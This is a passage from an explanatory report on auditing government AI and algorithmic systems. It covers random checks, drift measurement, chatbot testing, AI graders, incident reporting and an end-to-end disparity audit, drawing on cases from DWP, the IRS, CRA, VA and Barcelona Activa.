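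An auditor can improve on this by concentrating checks where missed cases are likely, such as just below the score that triggers a flag. *Who Is the Regression About?* recommends sampling records by both score band and flag status, and warns that the common practice of checking only flagged records overlooks important errors. In one of its examples, a pilot of 400 records contained only four missed cases, too few to draw a conclusion, while a pilot of 1,500 was enough to show where to check next.

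If an auditor checks some kinds of cases more often than others, a simple average of the results can be misleading. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which the outcome rises with the score and has a true average of 0.5. The auditor checks every case that scores in the upper half and a small share of the rest. If that share is one in ten, the average of the checked cases is about 0.70. To correct this, the auditor counts each checked low-scoring case ten times, since it represents ten similar cases.

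DWP already does random checks alongside its model for benefit advances. It sends staff a mixture of high-risk requests and a random control group, and doesn't tell them which is which or give them a risk score. This is a good design because staff who knew the model had flagged a request might look harder for fraud. DWP found that in 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection.

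However, a claimant can't tell from the "three times" figure how often the model is wrong. If staff had found fraud in 2 per cent of the control group, they would have found it in about 6 per cent of flagged requests, and about 94 in every 100 people flagged would have been honest. The department gives the ratio in its assessment but not the two rates, and it withholds the scale of use from its public record of the model. A referral also counts as correct when a member of staff refuses the payment, so any mistaken refusals make the model look more accurate than it is. A separate expert review of some refusals would show how large this effect is.

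DWP also compared referrals by group. Some older age groups were more likely to be referred than people aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were less likely to be correct, which suggests the model flagged too many people in those groups. Non-UK nationals were also referred more often than UK nationals, but their referrals were correct about as often. The department took both results as reasons to retrain the model. The nationality result is harder to interpret, because a model that worked equally well for both groups would produce the same pattern if more fraudulent requests were made under non-UK nationalities. Breaking down the control group's results by nationality could help settle this.

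Agencies may also have random checks done for other purposes. In its National Research Program, the IRS examines a random sample of returns to estimate how much tax people fail to report, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022). These examinations are separate from the ones it uses to collect money. A specialist team at DWP checks a sample of claims for the annual estimates in *Fraud and error in the benefit system*. An auditor could run a fraud score on cases like these, whose correct answers are already known, and see how many of the errors it would have flagged. However, the samples may be too small for a narrow purpose. For example, DWP estimated fraud and error on £0.8 billion of advances at between zero and £60 million.

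### The IRS models without results

The IRS has good random data on tax returns in general but had much less evidence about how its AI models performed. In May 2025 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, reported on four models. One chooses up to three issues for staff to examine on individual returns that an older formula has already selected. Another, still in a pilot, selects the individual returns. The Line Anomaly Recommender scores returns from corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million, and the fourth looks for risk in large partnerships.

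These models learn what returns usually look like and score how far each return departs from that pattern. The Line Anomaly Recommender, for instance, estimates every line of a return from the other lines and compares its estimates with what the company reported. An unusual return isn't necessarily wrong, so the IRS must examine it to find out whether a high score means unpaid tax.

TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) found that the IRS lacked sufficient processes to tell whether its case selection models worked better than the methods they replaced. The IRS had tested the models with pilots and past examination results, but only before putting them into use. The corporate model went live in March 2021, but the division using it still had no specific data on the results of the examinations that followed from it.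 For the partnership model, the IRS had opened examinations of 82 returns from partnerships with average assets of more than $10 billion, but no results were available yet.

Some of this delay is unavoidable, since a large partnership examination can take years, but it can distort early results. The IRS judges its selections partly by the no-change rate, the share of examinations that end with no change to the return. IRS managers told TIGTA that no-change examinations tend to close sooner, so the rate starts high and falls as the harder cases finish. An auditor can avoid this distortion by comparing old and new models on returns from the same year, after the same length of time, and by counting the cases still open.

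In its pilot, the model for selecting individual returns would have brought in more tax per hour of examination than the existing method, but more of its examinations would have ended with no change to the return. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the IRS weighs extra revenue against the burden on people who did nothing wrong, which more data can't settle. IRS managers had not decided whether to deploy the model.

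TIGTA recommended that the IRS use examination results to monitor and refine its models. It suggested, for example, checking whether the issues a model picked led to tax adjustments, and whether examiners kept finding productive issues that the model had missed. It also recommended a measurement plan with metrics for performance and drift, and combining several algorithms where appropriate. The IRS agreed with all three recommendations. It said it had already combined algorithms where appropriate, and that carrying out the other two would depend on staffing and expected Treasury guidance. In January 2026, the federal inspectors general's website still listed the recommendations as open.

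Using the results of closed examinations to refine the models is better than ignoring them, but these results have selective labels too, so the IRS would risk a feedback loop if it relied on them alone. It had begun to address this for partnerships by reviewing a sample of returns that the model had scored as having no risk. The IRS may also need to check whether examiners are consistent, because managers told TIGTA that different employees had got different outcomes when they classified the same pool of individual returns by hand.

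### Measuring drift

While an agency waits for examination results, it can at least watch whether the incoming cases, or the scores they get, have changed. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each score band now with the share in an earlier baseline period:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the baseline share in band *i*, aᵢ is the current share, and ln is the natural logarithm. By convention, analysts treat a total below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift.

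Suppose 60 per cent of claims used to fall in the low-risk band, 30 per cent in the medium and 10 per cent in the high, and the shares are now 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

| Band | Baseline | Now | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 50% | −0.10 × ln(0.50/0.60) = 0.018 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 10% | 20% | 0.10 × ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.069 |

The total is about 0.09, below the usual alarm level, even though the high-risk band has doubled. With 100,000 claims, 10,000 more people now face extra checks, and staff have twice as many files to review. So an agency should also set an alarm for each band, based on how many extra cases would cause trouble. It should keep comparing against the original baseline too. If the high-risk band grew by one percentage point a month, a comparison with the previous month would never raise an alarm.

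The more serious limit is that the PSI does not measure whether scores are right. In the earlier fraud example, suppose all the people behind the 800 detected frauds learn how to avoid a flag. The flagged share falls from 5.75 to 4.95 per cent of claims, which gives a PSI of about 0.001, even though the score no longer detects any fraud. Conversely, a wave of redundancies might bring in many new kinds of claim and push the PSI well over 0.25, even if the score assesses them accurately.

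The PSI is therefore best used as an easily calculated signal to check some cases. To find out whether errors have increased, the agency has to find the correct answers for a fresh random sample and compare the error rate with the previous one. NIST notes that these answers are often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment, and that agencies and companies still lack agreed thresholds for action. An agency can set its own thresholds in advance. For example, it might decide to investigate if the error rate rises by two percentage points and suspend the system if it rises by five, provided that its samples are large enough to detect those changes.

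Retraining a model on recent data is a common response to drift, and the IRS trains its corporate model on the latest year's returns for this reason. This should keep the model's baseline for a normal return up to date, but the IRS would still need examination results to know whether unusual returns are the ones with unpaid tax.

### Trying a new version on live cases

Before it switches to a retrained model or a vendor's update, an agency can run a shadow test, in which the new version works on the same live cases as the old one but staff don't see its output. This can save a lot of expert time, because experts can compare the versions by reviewing only the cases where they disagree. Suppose two versions of a fraud score each give a yes or no on 10,000 claims and disagree on 300. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their number of errors comes from those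 300 claims. If experts review the 300 blind and find the new version right on 180 and the old one right on 120, the new version made 60 fewer errors on the 10,000 claims. To estimate how many errors the two versions share, the experts would also need to review a sample of the other 9,700.

Some of the 300 will be claims that only the new version flagged. Normally nobody would investigate these, so the agency has to arrange extra checks to find out whether the new flags are right. A shadow test also can't show how caseworkers would react to the new output, or what a member of the public would type after reading a different answer. For that, the agency needs a small live trial that randomly assigns cases to the new version. The IRS ran a controlled pilot of this kind before it replaced staff with its model for picking issues on individual returns.

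### Testing a chatbot

A chatbot has no score bands to watch, and it can word a correct answer in many ways. The usual approach is to keep a fixed set of questions, perhaps 300, each with an approved answer and the official page that supports it. The agency runs the set every week and after each update. The set should include badly spelled questions, questions in other languages, and some that the chatbot should refuse or pass to a person. Someone must also update the approved answers when the rules change, or the agency will mark correct answers as wrong.

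If the vendor knows the test questions, it can correct those answers and leave similar ones wrong. The agency should keep some of the test questions secret and add a fresh random sample of real questions each month, with personal details removed. The repeated questions are best for detecting change, because any difference in the results must come from the chatbot, its sources or chance. The fresh ones give a better estimate of how often the public gets a wrong answer.

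Each question needs several runs because the answers vary. But running 300 questions five times gives much less information than running 1,500 different questions once, since a chatbot that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. Statisticians measure how similar the answers to the same question are with a correlation, ρ, and divide the total number of answers by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of runs per question. With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,500 answers give about as much information as 500 independent ones. The agency should report both the share of all answers that were wrong and the share of questions with at least one wrong answer, because unreliable answers to a single question about eligibility could affect thousands of people.

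In the best-known test of a government chatbot in Canada, the Auditor General asked Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, only six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two accurately, while other publicly available AI tools got five of the six right. The test was part of an audit that also covered the agency's phone staff. Nardi (2025) reported in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* that people had asked Charlie more than 18 million questions since its launch in 2020.

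Six questions are too few to support the article's headline that Charlie was wrong most of the time. Even if the auditors had drawn them at random, two right answers out of six would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 4 to 78 per cent. The range for the other tools would be about 36 to nearly 100 per cent, so the two ranges overlap considerably. The test was still a fair warning, because a specialised government chatbot had failed on four tax questions. An agency that was measuring the chatbot's accuracy properly could have replied with a better figure.

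The audit's result is also only weak evidence about the chatbot that people use now. The version tested was rule-based, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the audit came out, the Canada Revenue Agency expanded a generative version to cover more subjects, according to its *100-day Service Improvement Plan*. The agency told Parliament that this version had been about 90 per cent accurate in tests before release. But Nardi also quotes the agency as saying that the number of correct answers in live use "cannot be precisely determined" without reviewing every transcript.

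Auditors don't need a system's exact accuracy, and can estimate it from a random sample of answers. If accuracy is around 90 per cent, checking 865 randomly chosen answers gives a margin of error of two percentage points, even if the system has given many millions. Experts could check a sample of that size in a few weeks.

The Canada.ca Experience Office, another part of the Canadian government, had already done something close to this. In the second trial of its chatbot, AI Answers, experts evaluated 994 of the 2,866 questions people asked. They found 95 per cent accuracy, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points if the questions were a random sample. Accuracy rose to 96.7 per cent in the third trial, but the improvement is hard to interpret because the chatbot was now on 112 web pages instead of 12 and attracted different questions. Positive user feedback fell from 77 to 65 per cent between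 the same two trials, which is a reason not to use feedback as a measure of accuracy. The office also found more errors in answers to follow-up questions, which a test using a fixed set of single questions would miss. The experts discovered outdated official web pages too, so fixing some wrong answers required updating the pages rather than improving the model.

### Using AI to grade AI

Checking hundreds of answers a month is expensive, so many organisations use another language model to grade them. In the third AI Answers trial, 174 of the 1,155 evaluations came from an automatic grader, which scored answers similar to earlier ones. An AI grader can read every conversation overnight. It is most reliable when it has an approved answer to compare with, and least reliable when it has to interpret the law on its own.

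A grader also makes mistakes, and they may be the same as the chatbot's. If both rely on an outdated web page, the grader will pass the outdated answer. Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits an AI auditor. Experts can measure the grader's error rates by checking a random sample of the answers it failed and of those it passed.

Suppose a grader marks 500 of 10,000 chatbot answers as wrong, which suggests an error rate of 5 per cent. Experts check 200 of those 500 and agree that 160, or 80 per cent, are wrong. They also check 400 of the 9,500 answers that the grader passed and find that 12, or 3 per cent, are wrong. The corrected estimate is 500 × 0.80 + 9,500 × 0.03 = 685 wrong answers, or 6.9 per cent, with a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the answers that the grader passed, so the agency should use any extra expert time to check more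 of those.

The experts have to repeat these checks for each language and major topic, because a grader that works well on opening hours may do badly on disability benefits. The agency should also record the grader's version and keep it fixed. Otherwise, an update to the grader could change the measured error rate even if the chatbot stayed the same.

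## Operating records, complaints and incident reports

An auditor needs records from the day of the decision to find out what happened to a particular claimant, because random checks only show how often a system goes wrong.

### What to record about each decision

Suppose a benefits office stops a woman's payments for working too many hours, and she appeals six months later. She wrote on her form that she worked 12 hours a week, but the figure in the decision letter is 21. If the office kept only the form and the letter, an auditor can see the mistake but not where it came from. The caseworker may have mistyped the number, or the AI assistant may have swapped the digits when it summarised the file. The table lists the records that would let an auditor tell which happened.

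| Record | What it might show in this case |
|---|---|
| Input | The form said 12, and the scan was legible |
| Output | The assistant's summary said 21 |
| Model and prompt version | Which other claims went through the same model with the same instructions |
| What the caseworker saw | The summary filled the screen, and the form was one click away |
| What the caseworker did | Approved the decision after 40 seconds without opening the form |
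| Final outcome | The office stopped the payments on 14 March |
| Appeal | The office restored the payments because the figure was wrong |

The office has to save the output itself, because a generative model may write a different summary if the auditor runs it again. It also needs a separate record of what the caseworker saw, because software can show a score as a coloured band or hide it, as DWP does when it passes requests for benefit advances to staff. The 40 seconds are weaker evidence, since the caseworker might have read the form earlier that day.

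These records are often kept in different places. Even if the contract gives the office access to the vendor's logs, the caseworker's actions may be recorded in the office's own software and the appeal in a tribunal's files. An auditor can link the three sets of records only if they use the same case number.

### Privacy and how long to keep records

A full log of an AI assistant's work would be so sensitive that a leak could do more harm than the errors the log was meant to reveal. The office can reduce this risk by storing a link to each document instead of a second copy, as long as the case system keeps old versions. It can also restrict who may open the log and record each time someone does. Timings of caseworkers' actions are sensitive too, and staff should know in advance whether managers may use these timings in disciplinary cases.

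The office should keep the full record at least until the deadline for appeals has passed and an auditor has had a chance to examine it. It could then delete most of the log and keep the disputed cases and a random sample without names. Even without names, a rare illness and a small town may be enough to identify someone.

Deleting records too early also limits what auditors can examine. When federal auditors began examining the IRS's chat service in August 2024, the vendor's system provided only 18 months of report data, so they could get nothing from before February 2023, although the service had started in 2017.

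### The IRS chat service and its unreliable numbers

TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) covers the IRS chat service for people who owe tax or haven't filed a return. The service offers live chat, in which IRS employees type the answers, and an automated chatbot, which the IRS added in December 2021. The chatbot gives preprogrammed answers and uses no generative AI.

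The IRS started live chat as a pilot in November 2017 and made it permanent in June 2025 without assessing whether it was effective. Officials had said that live chat saved time and that the chatbot reduced phone calls, but they had no analysis to support either claim.

Auditors examined monthly statistics on IRS chats from February 2023 to December 2024 and found that one employee had apparently handled 603 chats at once, although the software allowed only three. IRS technical staff thought that employees might be leaving finished chats open, which would inflate both the recorded length of chats and the number recorded as overlapping. The staff sent the vendor a fault ticket in July 2025, and they and the vendor were still looking for the cause in December.

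The figure of 603 was easy to spot as an error. More than 16,000 hourly records suggested overlapping chats, but only 193 of them showed an average above the limit. In other records, the same fault could have counted one chat as two or three without anyone noticing. The fault also prevented managers from using the statistics to check whether a later limit was working. In April 2025 the IRS limited employees to one chat at a time, but that autumn's statistics still showed some with as many as 11.

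The auditors read the chat transcripts of 40 employees whose numbers suggested overlapping chats and confirmed that 24 had handled several at once. Twelve of the 24 did so while at least one chat involved a taxpayer's private account, which raises the risk of sending someone's tax details to the wrong person. The auditors did not choose the 40 at random, so the result can't be used to estimate how common this was among all employees.

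The counts of how chats ended didn't add up either. Each chat should have had one resolution code, but the statistics for 2023 and 2024 showed 635,684 codes for 613,056 chats. Some employees had entered several codes and others none. Since the missing codes partly cancel out the extra ones, the surplus of 22,628 understates the number of mistakes. Managers knew the totals didn't match but had not investigated.

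TIGTA calculated from these figures that 54 per cent of live chats, which connect taxpayers with employees rather than a chatbot, went unresolved. The calculation relies on the same faulty data and includes 136,838 chats that taxpayers abandoned before reaching an employee. Without those, the unresolved share would be about 42 per cent. But the IRS counted a chat as resolved if the employee referred the taxpayer to another part of the agency, so some of those problems may have continued elsewhere. Employees also had no way to record why they had told someone to phone instead, so the IRS couldn't find out what to fix.

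The auditors tested the chatbot separately in March 2025. Of the 206 paths they followed through its menus, 29 contained a response that needed improvement, such as a broken link. They also typed in 53 keywords, and for 44 of them the chatbot didn't recognise the term or gave an insufficient answer. It didn't recognise "Debit Card", and it answered some terms with programming code. The auditors chose the keywords themselves, so the failure rate for real users may have been higher or lower. The Spanish version had only menus, so Spanish speakers couldn't type questions.

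Users could have reported these problems when the chatbot asked, at the end of a session, whether the information had helped. It then told them that the IRS was collecting the answers to improve its service, but officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers. Live chat had not offered a survey since September 2022.

The IRS agreed with all nine of the auditors' recommendations and reported that it had fixed the links and the insufficient answers. It was vaguer about the data, promising to identify options for checking the numbers and then make recommendations.

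### Complaints, appeals and silence

Complaints can point to a fault that no test covered. If three people complain that a chatbot gave them last year's benefit rate, the chatbot is probably using an outdated page, and the agency can check that the same day. Error rates are much harder to estimate from complaints or appeals, because people who complain or appeal differ from those who don't.

The overturn rate, the share of appeals that change the original decision, is especially easy to misread. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 claims and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. If 20 per cent of the wrongly refused people appeal, and 2 per cent of the others do, the office gets 200 justified appeals and 180 unjustified ones. If it decides every appeal correctly, the overturn rate is 53 per cent, although only 10 per cent of refusals were wrong. If a longer form then deters half of the people in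 each group who would have appealed, the number of appeals falls from 380 to 190, and the office may think its decisions have improved even though 1,000 refusals are still wrong.

An overturned decision doesn't always mean the system made a mistake. The claimant may have supplied a medical certificate that the agency hadn't seen. An agency should therefore record the reason for each reversal. Its overturn rate should also include cases it conceded before a hearing. Otherwise, it could lower the rate by conceding the cases it was sure to lose.

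A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system works. A claimant may not know that AI was involved, may not realise that the answer was wrong, or may be too ill or busy to appeal. If a chatbot gives 200 people the wrong answer, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of noticing and complaining, the chance that nobody complains is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67 per cent. In Michigan, few people appealed against fraud findings from the MiDAS period, but the state reversed about 70 per cent of the unappealed findings when it reviewed them.

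Reports from officials need the same caution. MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* summarises a survey that found about 90 per cent of Japanese government agencies were using generative AI by September 2025 and none had reported a risk incident. With so many agencies using it, it seems likely that some mistakes went unnoticed or unreported.

### Turning single reports into a statistical finding

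An agency can learn more from complaints if it pools them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) proposes a way to do this. People affected by a particular AI system report bad experiences with it, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. The administrator could be the vendor, the agency or an outside body.

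Dai and colleagues take as their model the US database of suspected vaccine side effects. Officials use it to look for side effects that are reported unusually often, and don't treat a single report as proof. The US consumer finance regulator instead passes each complaint in its database to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but as far as Dai and colleagues know, none has led to enforcement or new laws.

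An earlier paper with some of the same authors supplies the statistics. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses the system. If a group is over-represented, its members must either suffer more harm or file more reports for the same amount of harm. An administrator who is willing to assume a limit on the second can work out the first:

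relative risk ≥ (share of reports / share of users) / *b*

Here relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate, and *b* is the most reports per harm the group could file, as a multiple of the average. Suppose people over 60 make up 20 per cent of claimants but file 35 per cent of reports, which is 1.75 times their share. If they file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as average (*b* = 1.25), their relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, meaning the system harms them at least 40 per cent more often than average.

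After only 20 reports, a share of 35 per cent could easily be due to chance. An administrator who checks the data after every report will also eventually see a false pattern. One of the paper's methods avoids this by treating each report as a small bet. In the example, over-reporting alone could raise the over-60s' share to 25 per cent, so the administrator bets that the true share is higher than that.

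A simplified version starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.3 for each report from someone over 60 and by 0.9 for each other report. If the over-60s' true share of reports is 25 per cent, the score doesn't grow on average, because 0.25 × 1.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200. An administrator who watches ten groups this way and raises an alarm when a score reaches 200 has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the over-60s' true share is 35 per cent, the alarm will typically come after about 230 reports.

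The researchers tried their methods on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The methods would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the method and settings. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They also tested the methods on mortgage refusals, where they had to simulate who would report. The betting method took an average of about 400 to more than 16,000 reports to raise a first alarm, depending mainly on how large a disparity the researchers required.

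The weak point is *b*, which nobody can work out from the reports alone. If a group suffers twice as much harm but is half as likely to report it, its share of reports will look normal. That could well happen to people who speak little English or are afraid of losing their benefits. The comparison also can't detect a system that harms every group equally. It also requires the agency to know each group's share of claimants, and DWP, for example, doesn't know this for most legally protected characteristics. So an agency should take an alarm seriously, but it still needs random checks when there is no alarm.

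### Safety reports at the Department of Veterans Affairs

Any scheme of this kind depends on people knowing that AI was involved. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans, lets staff use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patients' information. Clinicians can paste the output into a patient's record. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned in January 2026 that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of these tools.

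According to the VA Office of Inspector General's final review, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026), the department's patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year. Inspectors searched the system for mentions of AI and found none.

The tools have very likely contributed to at least one error. Staff had shared 135 prompts (instructions for the tools) in an internal app, and 79 were for clinical work, mostly writing notes. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical documentation that found a 1.5 per cent rate of invented content. In 44 per cent of those cases, the invention could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected it. The study didn't cover VA's tools, and the inspectors didn't test them, so the error rate at VA is unknown.

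The form had no category for AI, which explains the zero. If AI invented a dose that led to an overdose, a safety manager might file the case as a medication error. The inspectors also could not search the medical records for text that AI wrote, because nothing in the records identifies it. VA had treated a similar tool, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as a high-impact use with extra safeguards, but it had not done so for the chat tools, which its AI leaders compared to search engines.

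VA now plans to add an AI category to the form and teach staff to recognise AI-related errors. It aims to carry out the inspectors' recommendations by April 2027. The new category will help only when the person filling in the form knows that AI was involved. An automatic label on AI-written text would be more useful, because VA could compare corrections in labelled and unlabelled notes without waiting for anyone to report a problem. The label would have to survive copying and pasting, which may be hard to arrange.

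### Incident reporting schemes

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and sets out seven choices in designing one for AI. These include who files and receives reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, what happens after a report is filed, and whether to include near misses, in which someone catches the error before it does harm.

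Under *Preparedness and operations*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, federal agencies have until 15 December 2026 to give staff and the public a way to report AI safety concerns. A senior official or governance body must oversee the response to any incident. The Digital Transformation Agency defines an incident as an event that leads to harm, such as injury or a violation of someone's rights. If a social worker deletes an invented mention of suicidal thoughts from an AI-generated summary before saving it, that near miss does not count as an incident. Agencies may widen the definition, and they should include near misses because these can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

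Agencies may also fail to report incidents they know about. Cyber Daily's *Government agencies simply aren't reporting cyber incidents to the ASD* (2026) reports that only 35 per cent of Australian federal bodies told the national cyber agency about at least half of the security incidents they observed in 2024–25. AI errors are often harder to recognise than security breaches, so they could be reported even less often.

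In Japan, a chief AI officer in each ministry manages risk cases and reports likely high-risk projects to an advisory board, according to Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines*. Ministries also report regularly on their use of AI. According to the minutes in Digital Agency's *The 3rd Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* (2026), one member objected that the summary of these reports was too coarse to suggest what to do next. The member suggested adding at least a brief description of each system and its purpose, but acknowledged that more detail would mean more work for the ministries.

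US supporters of a federal incident database argue that the government usually learns of AI failures from the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. But Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* suggests that a draft scheme for the Defense Department could make contractors less willing to share unfinished models if the government reports their weaknesses widely. An agency could reduce this concern by keeping technical details confidential while it investigates, but it should still tell the people whose cases may have been handled wrongly.

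An agency needs operating records to find everyone affected by an error. If a benefits office learns that its assistant misreported 12 hours as 21, it can search the log for every claim the same version summarised, check the hours against the original forms, and correct the mistakes, even for claimants who never complained.

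## Auditing the whole decision process

A decision process can harm people even when its software works as intended. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits office, Dienst Toeslagen, has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them an adviser. In May 2025 the national audit office warned that colleagues who look for fraud could read the advisers' notes, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). Testing the algorithm could show whether it finds the right parents, but not who reads the notes afterwards.

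Unequal treatment can also begin at a later step. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, reports on an internal analysis which found that the fraud unit at UWV, another Dutch benefits agency, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily. Choosing cases fairly, with or without software, wouldn't have evened out the size of the fines.

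An end-to-end audit follows cases through the whole process and compares groups at each step. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) reports such an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which matches jobseekers with employers' vacancies. The agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.

### Seven stages and the missing records

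| Stage | What happens | What the records lack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer sends the job's requirements, hours and pay | Any set procedure for reviewing the requirements |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes on the vacancy | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Search terms | The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords | The keywords |
| 4. Search | TalentClue matches and ranks profiles | Which filters the analyst used, including sex and age |
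| 5. Results | TalentClue returns the matching profiles | Who the search left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst picks candidates from the results | The reasons for each choice |
| 7. Employer | The employer interviews and hires | Systematic information on what happened after the shortlist |

The gap at stage 5 is especially serious. Suppose 400 registered jobseekers could do a warehouse job, 280 of them women and 120 men, and a search returns 30 women and 30 men. The search found 25 per cent of the suitable men but only 11 per cent of the suitable women, even though the results look balanced. Calculating those rates requires knowing who was in the original 400. The agency could have kept this information by saving each search, its results and a dated copy of the candidate list.

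Barcelona Activa also had no access to TalentClue's matching rules or to any fairness tests by the vendor. Galdón-Clavell therefore worked from the agency's operating data, about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy and records how far the candidate got, along with details such as sex, age, education and the job's salary band.

### The disparate impact ratio

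The main measure in the audit is the disparate impact ratio:

disparate impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the reference group

In the warehouse example, the ratio for women is 10.7 / 25, or 0.43. The 1978 US guidelines on employee selection treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. Spanish and EU law have no equivalent threshold, and Galdón-Clavell uses 0.80 as a benchmark, not a legal test.

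The ratio depends on which outcome an auditor counts. If analysts shortlist 8 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men, the ratio is 0.80. If the auditor counts rejections instead, the rates are 92 and 90 per cent and the ratio is 1.02. In a significance test, a very low p-value shows that the two groups' rates probably differ, but not that the true ratio is below 0.80, so a measured ratio of 0.79 may not differ reliably from one of 0.81.

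### What the Barcelona audit found

Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired. That puts their hiring rate at about 93 per cent of men's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlisting rates were less even:

| Comparison | First group | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, jobs under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Women, jobs at €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
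| Women, jobs over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Women, full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Women, part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Women aged 46–55, against men of that age | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |
| Non-binary candidates | 3.51% | 11.89% | 0.295 |

Some invented numbers show how an equal total can hide differences like these:

| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio |
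|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time jobs | 100 of 1,000 | 70 of 1,000 | 0.70 |
| Part-time jobs | 60 of 1,000 | 90 of 1,000 | 1.50 |
| All jobs | 160 of 2,000 | 160 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

Differences can also cancel out between stages. If analysts shortlist 10 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women, and employers then hire 20 per cent of the shortlisted men and 25 per cent of the shortlisted women, 2 per cent of each group get jobs. Something like this may have happened in Barcelona, where there were gaps in shortlisting but near parity in hiring. The hiring figures are uncertain, though, because the agency didn't systematically collect employers' decisions.

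Galdón-Clavell argues that the system would have passed an audit limited to overall selection rates. That is true of hiring rates, but women's overall shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points below men's in 2017, so even a simple audit of shortlisting would have found a gap that year.

By 2022 that gap had fallen to less than 1.3 points. Over the same period, shortlisting rates for both sexes fell by about half, from roughly 18 to 9 per cent, which alone would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points. The rest of the fall reflects a relative improvement for women, as the ratio of their rate to men's rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. The 2017 data cover only four months, so the starting point may be unusual. Even so, an auditor who examined only one of those years would have formed a misleading picture of the other.

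The figures for non-binary candidates come from 285 entries, which probably represent fewer than 285 people, since one person can appear in several entries. Analysts shortlisted candidates in 10 of those entries, compared with the 34 expected at the men's rate. This gap is worth investigating, but a few people with many entries each could account for much of it. The agency also forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers, but this could be due to chance. It forwarded Spanish candidates in only about 0.5 per cent of entries, and at that rate there is a 23 per cent chance that none of 285 entries would be forwarded.

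Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the data, although this group makes up 15.6 per cent of Barcelona's labour force. The disparate impact ratio can't reveal this gap, because a group with no entries has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell found it by comparing the candidates with an official labour survey. Older people may not have registered, analysts or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the dataset. The last explanation seems most likely, because even severe discrimination would rarely leave zero among 497,000 entries. The original registration records could show which explanation is correct.

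### What the Barcelona data can't separate

These results don't show how much of the disparity the software caused. The data don't include candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience, so an auditor can't compare equally suitable men and women. Analysts' choices, employers' requirements and differences between candidates could all contribute, and Galdón-Clavell says the available data aren't enough to separate their effects.

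Education is one possible explanation. Candidates with higher qualifications had shortlisting rates 40 to 42 per cent below those of high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level work. Women were the majority in several of these higher-qualification groups, so filtering out overqualified candidates could disadvantage women even if the filter did not use sex as an input.

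Candidates' preferences are another possible explanation. Galdón-Clavell rules them out for the full-time gap because analysts, not candidates, do the matching. But the audit also suggests that more applications may explain the fall in shortlisting rates, and labels one chart with the salary of the "role applied to". If candidates could apply for particular vacancies, their choices might explain part of the full-time gap. They might also help explain why women's matched vacancies paid an average of €1,147 less than men's, a gap that appeared within 15 of 20 sectors.

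Some of the audit's figures are also hard to reconcile:

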